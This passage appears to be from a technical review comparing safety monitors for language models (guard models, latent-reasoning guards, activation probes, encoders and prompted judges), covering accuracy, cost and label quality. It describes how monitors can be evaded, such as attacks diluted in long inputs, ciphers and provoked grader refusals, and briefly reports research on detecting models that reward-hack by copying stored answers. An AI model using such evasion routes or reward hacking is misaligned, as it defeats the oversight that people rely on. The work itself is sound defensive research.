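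The list of permitted content was as important as the list of forbidden content. Adding training data based on the permitted list improved jailbreak detection by more than 40% when the team held false alarms within fixed limits. Classifiers built on a model with no chat or safety training did best, probably because safety training teaches a model a definition of harm that can conflict with the classifier's policy. For example, a model that has learned to treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn that to apply a policy that covers only chemical weapons.

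Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers, built on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, with prompted judges using the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the judges with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples in the prompt. The trained classifiers stopped the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run. This supports OpenAI's point about labelled data and shows that a model can write the labels. The test somewhat favored the trained classifiers, because its jailbreaks targeted the chemical-weapons policy that had shaped the classifiers' training data.

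A redesigned system replaced these classifiers in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues changed how the monitors were combined but still trained them on synthetic data in the same way.

This method weakens one argument for using a language model as the monitor. Sharma and colleagues note that the same data could train other kinds of monitor, such as probes, and there is no obvious reason an encoder couldn't learn from it too. A company with a new policy could then generate examples and retrain a small encoder with much less labelling by hand. It would still need a capable language model to write the examples and would have to check that they resemble what real users type.

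### Reasoning without writing it down

Two guards from 2026, CoLaGuard and LR-Guard, learn from written reasoning but avoid the delay of writing it when they are in use.

CoLaGuard starts out as an ordinary reasoning guard. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data to write its reasoning in steps. They then retrained it in stages, each time deleting one more written step and putting a "latent" step in its place. At a latent step, the model feeds a vector back into itself without writing anything. In simplified form, that vector is

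next input = α h + (1 − α) e

where h is the model's latest output vector and e is a weighted average of the vectors for the tokens it considers likely to come next. During training, α falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The blend keeps the input close to the token vectors that the model is used to reading. The finished guard takes six latent steps and then writes its labels.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | Time per query | Tokens per query | Average F1 |
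|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, written reasoning | 4,408 ms | 289 | 83.77 |
| CoLaGuard, latent reasoning | 342 ms | 13 | 83.78 |
| Llama Guard 3, no reasoning | 111 ms | 4 | 75.55 |

CoLaGuard was about 13 times faster than GuardReasoner, with the same accuracy. Its lead over Llama Guard 3 is weaker evidence that reasoning helps, because Llama Guard 3 learned from different data under a different policy. A fairer comparison would be with the same Llama model trained on the same data with labels alone. Na made that comparison at a smaller size and found a tie. When Sai and colleagues removed CoLaGuard's latent steps, F1 fell to 80.92. But the model had trained with those steps, so removing them would probably hurt even if a model trained without them could do just as well.

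LR-Guard avoids even the six sequential steps. It adds 32 placeholder tokens after the user's prompt and processes them all in one pass (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). Eight tokens represent the most innocent reading of the prompt, eight the most harmful reading, and 16 the comparison between them. LR-Guard learned how to fill the tokens from ARBITER, a teacher model that writes out both readings and the comparison in full.

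With one prompt at a time, LR-Guard took 505 milliseconds and its teacher took 9,821, or 19.4 times as long. With 50 prompts at a time, the teacher took 10.9 times as long, so a busy service should expect the smaller speedup. The scores below are F1 on harmful prompts, for guards trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Best guard without reasoning | ARBITER, written reasoning | LR-Guard |
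|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.54 | 87.23 | 88.00 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.9 | 89.10 | 88.87 |
| ToxicChat | 82.21 | 82.30 | 83.69 |

LR-Guard kept its teacher's accuracy, but the guards without reasoning came within 1.5 points of it on every dataset. Reasoning may help more on unfamiliar data. When guards trained on ToxicChat were tested on WildGuardMix, LR-Guard scored 73.80 and a lightweight guard without reasoning scored 67.52, although the difference may come from model size. Islam and colleagues tested LR-Guard only on users' prompts, so its accuracy on model responses, which an output monitor mainly checks, is unknown.

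### Wording, rubrics and refusals

A judge's verdicts can change with the wording or layout of its prompt even when the policy stays the same. In the SafePyramid tests, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored more than twice as high when it judged one rule at a time as when it was given the whole policy. Llama Guard improved when its prompt included examples. An operator who edits a prompt should therefore rerun the judge on labelled exchanges and reset the threshold. This requires some of the labelling that judges are meant to avoid, though a test set can be far smaller than a training set.

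Judges with different rubrics also disagree about the same texts. In the bug-bounty program that tested a prototype of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, a language model graded answers by how many expected details they contained. When an answer needed half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to pass, nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions. When it needed similar detail, no report succeeded on more than five. Some participants also scored well by getting very long answers, which matched more rubric items without being more useful.

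Disagreement of this kind isn't always an error, since two companies with different policies should get different verdicts. But it means a figure such as "95% of attacks blocked" depends partly on the judge's rubric.

General models sometimes refuse to judge. In a public demonstration of its classifiers in February 2025, Anthropic used a prompted Claude to grade the answers that participants obtained. The grader refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Participants could run the grader again, but a monitor needs a rule for refusals. Counting them as flags creates false alarms, while counting them as passes lets attackers evade the monitor by provoking a refusal.

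### Whether the explanation is the reason

The claim that language-model judges can explain their decisions is harder to defend. Islam and colleagues cite research by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its answer. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy it was given. A moderator who passed such an explanation on to a banned user could be citing a rule that doesn't exist.

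Latent reasoning makes this worse because it leaves no text to read. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make biases in CoLaGuard's training data harder to detect. LR-Guard can write out its reasoning on request, but only after it has reached a verdict, so the text doesn't affect the decision. One person checked 100 of these explanations and found 15 whose conclusion contradicted the guard's verdict.

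There is better evidence that the placeholder tokens affect the verdict. Islam and colleagues replaced the tokens' internal values with those from another prompt. The guard generally became less confident in the correct answer when the other prompt had the opposite label, and more confident on average when it had the same label. This suggests that the tokens carry information the guard uses, but not that the written explanation describes that information accurately.

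Explanations can still help a reviewer if they contain something to check. LR-Guard has to copy the exact words that make a prompt unsafe, and a gpt-oss-safeguard explanation can cite a particular rule. A reviewer can check either one against the exchange and the policy in a few seconds, and overturn the verdict if the words are harmless or the policy has no such rule.

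## The case for probes on the watched model's activations

A language model has to form an internal representation of what the user wants before it can answer a question about nerve agents. A guard model or an encoder then processes the same text from scratch. Supporters of probes consider this wasteful because a probe can use what the watched model has already computed, often with far more parameters than any separate monitor that would be practical to run.

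*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, makes a bolder claim. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by cheating, for example by copying a stored answer. Goodfire compared average activations on simple code examples and found a pattern that accompanies this behavior. One of the internet passages that produced the pattern most strongly was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cheating that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss. "Know" is a strong word for this, but the results show that the activations contain information about cheating, which is all a monitor needs.

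He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more directly in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on exchanges written in five character ciphers. The model couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.60. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to use the ciphers without changing the probe, and the probe's AUROC rose to as much as 0.99, close to the 0.999 it reached on plain text. An encoder would have needed its own training in the ciphers. The experiment also shows a limit of probes, which can't detect harm that the watched model doesn't represent.

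### Why averaging fails on long inputs

For each token j, a linear probe computes the score sⱼ = w·aⱼ + b from that token's activations aⱼ, using the learned weights w and constant b introduced earlier. A monitor needs one verdict for the whole text, and the simplest way to get it is to average the scores of all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ

The sigmoid converts a score of 0 to a probability of 50%. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) averages the activations and scores the average, which gives the same result as averaging the individual scores when the probe is linear.

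Suppose harmless tokens score −2, harmful tokens score +6, and the monitor flags any text whose average score is above 0. A 20-token message with 10 harmful tokens averages +2, so the monitor flags it. If the same 10 tokens appear in a row inside a 1,000-token document, the average is −1.92 and the monitor misses them. The table compares this document with a harmless one of the same length, in which a single alarming word scores +6.

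| How the probe combines token scores | Ten harmful tokens in a row | One alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −1.92 | −1.99 |
| Highest average of 16 neighboring tokens | +3.0 | −1.5 |
| Highest exponential moving average | +5.99 | +2.0 |
| Highest single token | +6.0 | +6.0 |

In this example, each value of the exponential moving average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, so the influence of older tokens fades quickly. This average catches the harmful passage, but it also flags the harmless document, as does the maximum. The 16-token average classifies both correctly, though it would miss a harmful passage of four tokens or fewer.

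Google DeepMind encountered the long-input problem when it built probes to detect hacking requests to its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that an averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. Taking a maximum instead of an average keeps the surrounding text from diluting the signal of an attack, but a longer text gives the probe more chances to produce a stray high score.

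### Training on labels for whole exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues wanted a probe that could stop Claude partway through a response, but their training labels covered only whole exchanges. A conversation might begin with 500 words of ordinary chemistry and turn to weapons at the end, and the label "harmful" would apply to the opening as well. If another conversation began with the same words and stayed harmless, the data would label the same opening both ways. Standard training would push the probe toward a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

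Their solution has two parts. During training, they smooth the scores by averaging over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅)

They then weight the penalty at each position by how harmful the probe considers the text there:

L = Σₜ ωₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, BCE is the penalty for wrong probabilities that was also used to train Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and u runs over all scored positions. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favor high scores.

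In a harmful exchange where 1,000 opening positions score −4 and 16 later positions score +3, each later position gets e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of an opening position. The whole opening therefore gets only about 5% of the total weight, and the probe can keep scoring it as harmless with little penalty in training. In a harmless exchange, a stretch that wrongly scored +3 would get most of the weight, so training would lower its score sharply. This suits a monitor that checks text as it appears, because one false flag is enough to stop a response.

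When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues trained versions of the probe without these changes and tested them on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers. The version with neither change missed the most attacks, and the version with both missed the fewest. Probes that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 also worked better than probes that read only some layers. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but it flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did.

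He and colleagues, including Cunningham, think the weighting contributes to these false alarms. It concentrates training on a few high-scoring positions, so the probe can learn to react to technical terms that biologists also use in legitimate work. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and bases the penalty on that average. It also penalizes uneven scores in harmless exchanges, to discourage isolated spikes. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method raised recall by 35.55% relative to strong earlier streaming probes.

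The reason for the improvement is less clear. The windows overlap, so one high-scoring token raises 16 of them and can fill all eight places. The gain was also uneven. On chemical-weapons tests with Llama, the new method scored 81.7 (standard deviation 2.6) and the old one 78.9 (standard deviation 1.1) on a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false positive rates. The researchers acknowledge that long expert conversations full of technical terms still cause trouble.

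More detailed labels address the cause of the problem. At the AI developer Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained a probe to detect hacking by AI agents (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk and left it unlabelled if different plausible answers led to different verdicts. This produced more than a million labelled chunks for training.

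The team also trained the same kind of probe with one label per conversation. This probe was better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, but the probe trained on chunk labels was better at locating the harm. A company that wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment therefore has good reason to pay for chunk labels, though one that only wants to flag suspicious accounts for later review may not need them.

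### Attention, MultiMax and rolling windows

Kramár and colleagues tried to solve the long-input problem by changing how the probe combines tokens. Their probes read one layer near the middle of the model and pass each token's activations through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. An attention probe then learns two vectors. One, q, determines how much each token counts, and the other, v, determines how harmful it looks:

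score = Σⱼ αⱼ (v·yⱼ), with αⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·yₖ)

The probe can learn to give filler text little weight, but a long enough text can still outweigh the harmful part. If each of ten harmful tokens gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the ten together have 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token text, but only 0.15% in a million-token text.

MultiMax, a design the team introduced, replaces the weighted average with a maximum. It has several heads, each with its own vector vₕ, and each head picks out the token that scores highest for it:

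score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Adding a million harmless tokens doesn't change the MultiMax score unless one of them raises a head's maximum. For the same reason, MultiMax is sensitive to single alarming words, as is the maximum in the table above.

As a compromise, the rolling-window design computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. The team chose it for further experiments, although its overall error was statistically indistinguishable from that of the other leading designs.

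An automated search also produced designs like MultiMax. The researchers gave an attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the team selected for testing both used maximums similar to MultiMax's.

A more obvious solution is to train on long inputs. When the team trained an attention probe this way, its overall error was about the same as that of the best new designs, but training cost 22 times as much. Inputs had up to a million tokens, and the full set of activations didn't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips. The cost matters most to developers who retrain often or test thousands of designs, and it may be acceptable to a company that trains a probe once per model.

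Alfano and colleagues did train on long conversations, some with more than 200,000 tokens. Their probe is recurrent: it keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at each token, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the conversation's length. It has about 350,000 parameters. With 10,000 labelled chunks, it performed about as well as a probe that scored each token separately, but with more training data it was better at locating harm. Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe didn't benefit from training on more than about a quarter of their data. A more complex probe therefore seems worthwhile mainly for developers with a great many labels.

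The Gemini results also leave a gap for output monitoring, because Kramár and colleagues tested their probes only on what users sent to the model and left responses to future work.

### The cost per token

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per activation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on every layer needs

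2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. A classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe, and an encoder the size of LeanGuard needs about 790 million, roughly 2,100 times as many. The watched model uses about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to its computation.

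These figures cover only the arithmetic. The server also has to collect the activations, and an inline probe adds some delay. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on a graphics processor that was also serving the model to 64 users, the system's output fell by 4.8%. Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that existing tools for reading activations suit offline research and don't run inside the software that serves live traffic. Khatri's open-source library can run probes on live traffic, either inline or in the background.

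Because linear probes are so cheap, developers can afford to add to them. Oldfield and colleagues add terms that multiply activations together:

score = b + w·z + Σᵣ λᵣ (uᵣ·z)² + …

Here z is the average activation over the text, and training sets the numbers λᵣ and vectors uᵣ. The monitor computes the linear part first and adds the other terms only if the result is ambiguous. For some models and types of harmful request, these terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. But because z averages over all tokens, the monitor probably has the same weakness on long inputs.

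### When the watched model changes

Even an update to the same model can make a probe inaccurate. After fine-tuning, the same activations may no longer mean the same thing, and the probe will keep producing scores without any sign that they are wrong.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, personal data and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze the probes and retested them after 12 kinds of model update. With six layers and five training runs for each probe, this gave 2,520 usable combinations.

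Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little damage to the probes. Depending on the method, 0.8% to 3.3% of probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, and none fell below 0.70, the point below which Duan considers a probe unusable. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% lost that much and 13.75% became unusable. Results also varied widely by task. Across all the updates, 57% of the personal-data probes had a large drop, as did 36% of the harmful-request probes and 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from lookalikes.

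Most of the damage was repairable, evidently because the information had survived fine-tuning in a different form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model, fitted a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Of the 216 probes tested, 111 were damaged, and all of these met Duan's lenient standard for repair, which was to recover half the lost AUROC. The typical probe recovered much more. Repaired harmful-request probes scored 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951.

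Fine-tuning doesn't always damage a probe. He and colleagues' probe kept working after the model learned ciphers. Retraining a probe can also be easy. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) refitted a simple probe after several rounds of fine-tuning, using ten labelled pairs of texts each time, and its AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original. A developer that retests its probes after every update can therefore treat staleness as a maintenance problem, but staleness is more dangerous when a developer fine-tunes a model for each customer and assumes that the original probe still works.

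Duan's experiments don't cover replacing one model with a different one, and the repair requires both versions to have the same architecture.

### Risky topics and harmful requests

A security analyst may ask a model to explain how a piece of malware works, and a criminal may ask for help spreading the same malware. The requests share most of their vocabulary. A probe that has learned to detect the topic of malware will flag both.

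Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. Schwarz trained the probes on much easier data, with 100 openly harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions, then set the thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The main test used 70 of the pairs, with probes on five models.

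| | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1% | 69–99% |

The harmless requests in the broad test came from XSTest, so passing that benchmark did not show that a probe could handle legitimate work on dangerous subjects. Within a matched pair, the harmful request usually scored higher than the harmless one. But harmless requests about dangerous topics often scored higher than harmful requests about milder topics, so no single threshold worked well for all topics.

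More flexible classifiers, trained on the same easy data, made the opposite mistake of missing harmful requests. In the matched pairs, they caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests and flagged at most 21% of the harmless ones.

The training data seem to explain much of the failure. When Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs themselves, they reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, so the activations did contain the distinction. Classifiers that used only words or short strings of letters also failed when trained on the easy data, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. They reached about 0.95 when trained on matched pairs, which suggests that the pairs contain some wording cues to the correct label. The high scores from matched training may therefore be somewhat inflated.

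Production probes are trained on much larger and harder datasets than Schwarz's 200 requests, so a false positive rate of 69% or more is weak evidence of how they perform. But better data may not eliminate false positives. He and colleagues note that Anthropic's training data already included a substantial amount of harmless scientific text, and the probe still raised false alarms on such text. The exchange may also lack relevant context, such as whether a user has permission to test a company's network.

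### Surface cues and written rules

A probe can also score well without using the policy it is meant to enforce. Sadhu and colleagues studied monitors that check whether a situation breaks a written rule, such as a requirement to delete personal data within 90 days. They tested a probe on cases that each paired a rule with a scenario, drawn from 20 areas of law and company policy. Its AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from an unrelated area.

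The wording of the scenarios evidently revealed the correct labels. A classifier that counted words and ignored their order scored 0.896. A probe trained to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones scored 0.914, presumably because descriptions of violations sound negative. The researchers' own probe, trained on several datasets and tested on others, averaged 0.728, the same as word counting.

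They then built a test that removes these shortcuts. Each set pairs both of its rules with both of its scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. In one scenario the company keeps them for 30 days, and in the other for 400. Each rule and each scenario appears in one violation and one lawful case, so a monitor has to consider the rule and the scenario together. Word counting scored exactly 0.5, no better than guessing.

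| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probes trained on the earlier cases | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe retrained on the new test's cases | 0.67 |
| Guard models | 0.50–0.54 |
| LLM judge, immediate verdict | 0.51 |
| Same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.85 |

The guard models and the judge without reasoning did as badly as the probes, so the weakness is not specific to activations. The test seems to require several steps of comparison, which none of these monitors managed in a single pass. It is also stronger evidence than Na's benchmarks that written reasoning helps with complicated policies, although the researchers ran the reasoning judge on only 40 of the 200 sets.

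A probe that ignores written rules may be acceptable for a developer that enforces one fixed policy, because the probe's training examples can define what counts as harmful. A company that lets each customer write its own rules would face the same retraining problem as with LeanGuard, and the retrained probes might still fail on rules that depend on comparing dates or amounts.

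## What head-to-head comparisons show about accuracy

The most direct comparison of encoders with language models comes from Jeon and colleagues at PwC, an accounting and consulting firm. They fine-tuned two encoders (150 million and 400 million parameters) from the Ettin family, which Weller and colleagues built for their paired experiment. They trained these on 563,216 responses from 16 language models to 9,968 prompts, which were sent both plainly and in several kinds of attack.

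Seven automated judges, rather than people, labelled each of these responses by majority vote. Two of the judges were the guard models Llama Guard 3 and 4. The other five were general language models with prompts. Four of these followed the published safety benchmarks AILuminate, SorryBench, JailbreakBench and StrongReject, and the researchers call the fifth the Claude judge.

The test used 1,400 new prompts from JailbreakBench and AILuminate, again in several kinds of attack, and collected 42,899 usable responses from four frontier models. Two of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also supplied training responses, so the test measures how the encoders handle new prompts better than how they handle new models.

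| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if half the responses were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 | 0.88 |
| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 | 0.93 |
| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.781 | 0.507 | 0.615 | 0.67 |
| Ettin-150M encoder | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 | 0.72 |
| Ettin-400M encoder | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 | 0.87 |
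| Llama Guard 4 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 | 0.50 |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.319 | 0.90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 0.309 | 0.59 |
| StrongReject judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.172 | 0.900 | 0.289 | 0.85 |

By F1, both encoders beat the two Llama Guards and two of the prompted judges, and lost to the other three. They were also far faster than Llama Guard 4. But this ranking depends heavily on how rare harmful responses were in the test. The share that counted as harmful follows from the published figures:

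harmful share = precision × share flagged / recall

The AILuminate judge flagged 5.1% of responses, which implies that about 4.8% were harmful (0.743 × 5.1% / 0.792). When so few responses are harmful, even a modest false positive rate produces more wrong flags than right ones, which lowers F1 sharply.

The last column of the table recalculates F1 for a test in which half the responses are harmful. In that case

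F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F)

where R is recall and F is the false positive rate. Every monitor makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates as before, but the Claude judge rises from seventh place to second and the larger encoder overtakes the smaller one. The Llama Guards are near the bottom in the original ranking and at the bottom in the recalculated one.

The two encoders differ mainly in their thresholds. The 150-million-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.939 and the 400-million-parameter one 0.929, so the smaller model ranked responses at least as well. But at the thresholds the researchers chose on validation data, the smaller model flagged 4.8% of the test responses and the larger one 13.4%.

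This also affects how to read their results on attacks spread over several turns. The smaller encoder missed 33% to 51% of harmful responses, depending on the type of attack, and the larger one missed 12% to 18%. Llama Guard 4 missed more than either, at 63% to 75%. On single-turn attacks, the smaller encoder missed 30.5% and the larger one 13.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the larger encoder's lower miss rates to its size. But a monitor that flags almost three times as many responses would miss fewer harmful ones at any size, so a fair test would have compared the encoders at the same false positive rate.

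### What the test labels measure

Jeon and colleagues gave each response the label that its prompt had in the two benchmarks. This is a serious problem for a test of output monitors. If a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, its response is harmless but would be labeled "harmful", and a monitor that correctly passed it would be marked wrong.

The results don't fit that description of the labels well. AILuminate supplied 1,200 of the 1,400 prompts and sorts them by type of hazard, so labels based on the prompts should mark most of the test set as harmful. The Claude judge also caught 99.4% of the responses labeled harmful, which is hard to explain if many of them were refusals. A harmful share of 4.8% looks more like the rate at which attacks on frontier models succeeded. Elsewhere the researchers call the labels "human-adjudicated annotations", but they don't explain where the 4.8%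 comes from. Without that explanation, the F1 scores are weak evidence of how well any of these monitors recognizes harmful responses.

The AILuminate and JailbreakBench judges may also have had an advantage, because they follow the official scoring methods of the benchmarks that supplied the labels. The AILuminate judge came first, and it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written some of the responses. But the JailbreakBench judge missed half the harmful responses despite this scoring advantage, and the SorryBench judge came second without it.

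### When judges disagree

The training labels have a different weakness, which is that the seven judges often disagreed. Jeon and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement among several judges with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of cases on which a pair of judges agrees, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. If judges flagged 20% of responses overall, Pₑ would be 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

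Kappa across the training data was only 0.23. In the 20% example, pairs of judges with that kappa would agree about 75% of the time. On one type of multi-turn attack, kappa was 0.095, so a slightly different panel could easily have reversed a majority vote.

Much of the disagreement came from the judges' instructions. The StrongReject and Claude judges both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, yet they agreed barely more often than chance would produce (kappa 0.033). The SorryBench and AILuminate judges ran on models from different companies and reached a kappa of 0.668. StrongReject mainly checks whether the model complied with the request, while Llama Guard checks whether the text falls into a forbidden category, so a response can easily pass one test and fail the other.

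To get cleaner labels, the researchers kept only responses that no judge flagged or that at least five flagged. This removed 45% of the training data and raised kappa to 0.805, an inevitable increase because the filter selects for agreement. On a similarly filtered part of the test set, F1 for the smaller encoder rose from 0.547 to 0.800. They concluded that noisy labels limited the scores more than the encoder design did.

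The Claude judge's F1 on the same subset rose from 0.319 to 0.999. When only the Claude judge flagged a harmless response, that response had one vote, so the filter deleted it and the mistake no longer counted against the judge. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' perfect precision on this subset is "by construction". Filtering removes hard cases along with mislabelled ones, and removing either would raise scores.

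A better test of their conclusion is whether cleaner training labels produced a better encoder. Training the larger encoder on the filtered labels instead of all labels raised its F1 on the subset from 0.851 to 0.900 but lowered its AUROC from 0.993 to 0.984. The smaller encoder showed the same pattern. Filtering therefore seems to have changed how readily the encoders flagged responses more than how well they ranked them.

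Label errors can still greatly distort measured recall when harm is rare. Suppose 4.8% of responses are truly harmful, and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. A perfect monitor would pass all the mislabeled responses, but they would count as misses, so its measured recall would be only 83%. On such a test, a gap of a few points between two good monitors is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

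### Checking judges against people

Human labels give a firmer basis for comparison. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges on 596 HarmBench responses that people had labelled by majority vote. A dedicated safety classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general models prompted as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the one with the lowest recall missed about 94% of the harmful responses.

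The dedicated classifier had some advantage because these responses come from a set made to validate HarmBench's own classifier. The result is better evidence for training a model on the task than for using an encoder, since a dedicated classifier can be a large language model. But it reverses the pattern in PwC's data, where the Claude judge flagged far too much. Prompted judges don't seem to consistently flag too much or too little, so an operator can't correct for a judge's bias without testing that particular judge.

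Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that judges become unreliable measures of robustness under the conditions in which researchers test jailbreaks. Models differ in how they write, attacks distort their output, and some scenarios are much more ambiguous than others. Earlier checks of judges mostly ignored these factors or studied them one at a time. In an audit with 6,642 human-verified labels, the researchers found that the factors interact unpredictably.

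Their conclusion applies closely to PwC's training labels, which came from judges reading the output of 16 models under attack. It applies less to a judge that monitors ordinary traffic, where most text is neither adversarial nor distorted, but small changes can matter there too. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that minor changes to responses, which didn't affect their safety, raised a judge's miss rate by as much as 0.24, more than the difference in recall between the AILuminate judge and the smaller encoder.

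### Probes against prompted Gemini models

The best comparison of probes with language models comes from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tested probes that detect hacking from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash against three models prompted to act as judges: Flash itself, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Flash Lite. All the monitors read only users' inputs.

They combined nine error rates into one score. In simplified form,

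error = (50A + 2B + 5M) / 57

A is the average false positive rate on two sets of ordinary prompts. B is the average on two sets of harmless prompts about security, such as a question about how a past breach happened. M is the average miss rate on five sets of attacks. The weights reflect a product in which attacks are rare, stopping an ordinary user is a serious problem, and occasionally stopping a security question is acceptable.

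| Monitor | Ordinary prompts flagged (A) | Harmless security prompts flagged (B) | Attacks missed (M) | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 9.9% | 19.0% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe (rolling window) | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 0.8% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 6.18% |

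The weighted error is not the share of verdicts that are wrong. Flash has a weighted error of 2.04% but misses more than one in nine attacks.

The selected probe ranked between the two larger models and Flash Lite, even though it costs a tiny fraction of what they do. It flagged fewer harmless security prompts than Flash did, but about twice as many ordinary ones, and those errors are weighted heavily. Flash Lite did badly largely because it missed 55% of the attacks hidden in long inputs, while the selected probe missed 3%. The averaging probe missed 99% of them, for the reason explained earlier.

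Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the rolling-window probe outperforms all the language models, but in these results its error was 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's. The claim may be left over from earlier work in which the team gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weighting, the selected probe had a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%). The team reports both sets of results and says it changed the weights because the old ones led to extremely high miss rates.

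The reversal occurred because the team could choose a new threshold for the probe's scores under each set of weights, whereas the prompted models gave only a verdict, so their errors stayed the same. Under the old weights, the probe flagged only 0.3% of ordinary prompts and missed 29% of attacks. Developers who care mainly about false alarms can therefore adjust a probe's threshold to reduce them, which is harder with a judge that returns only a verdict. The team tried eight other prompts for the judges, but those that reduced one kind of error increased the other.

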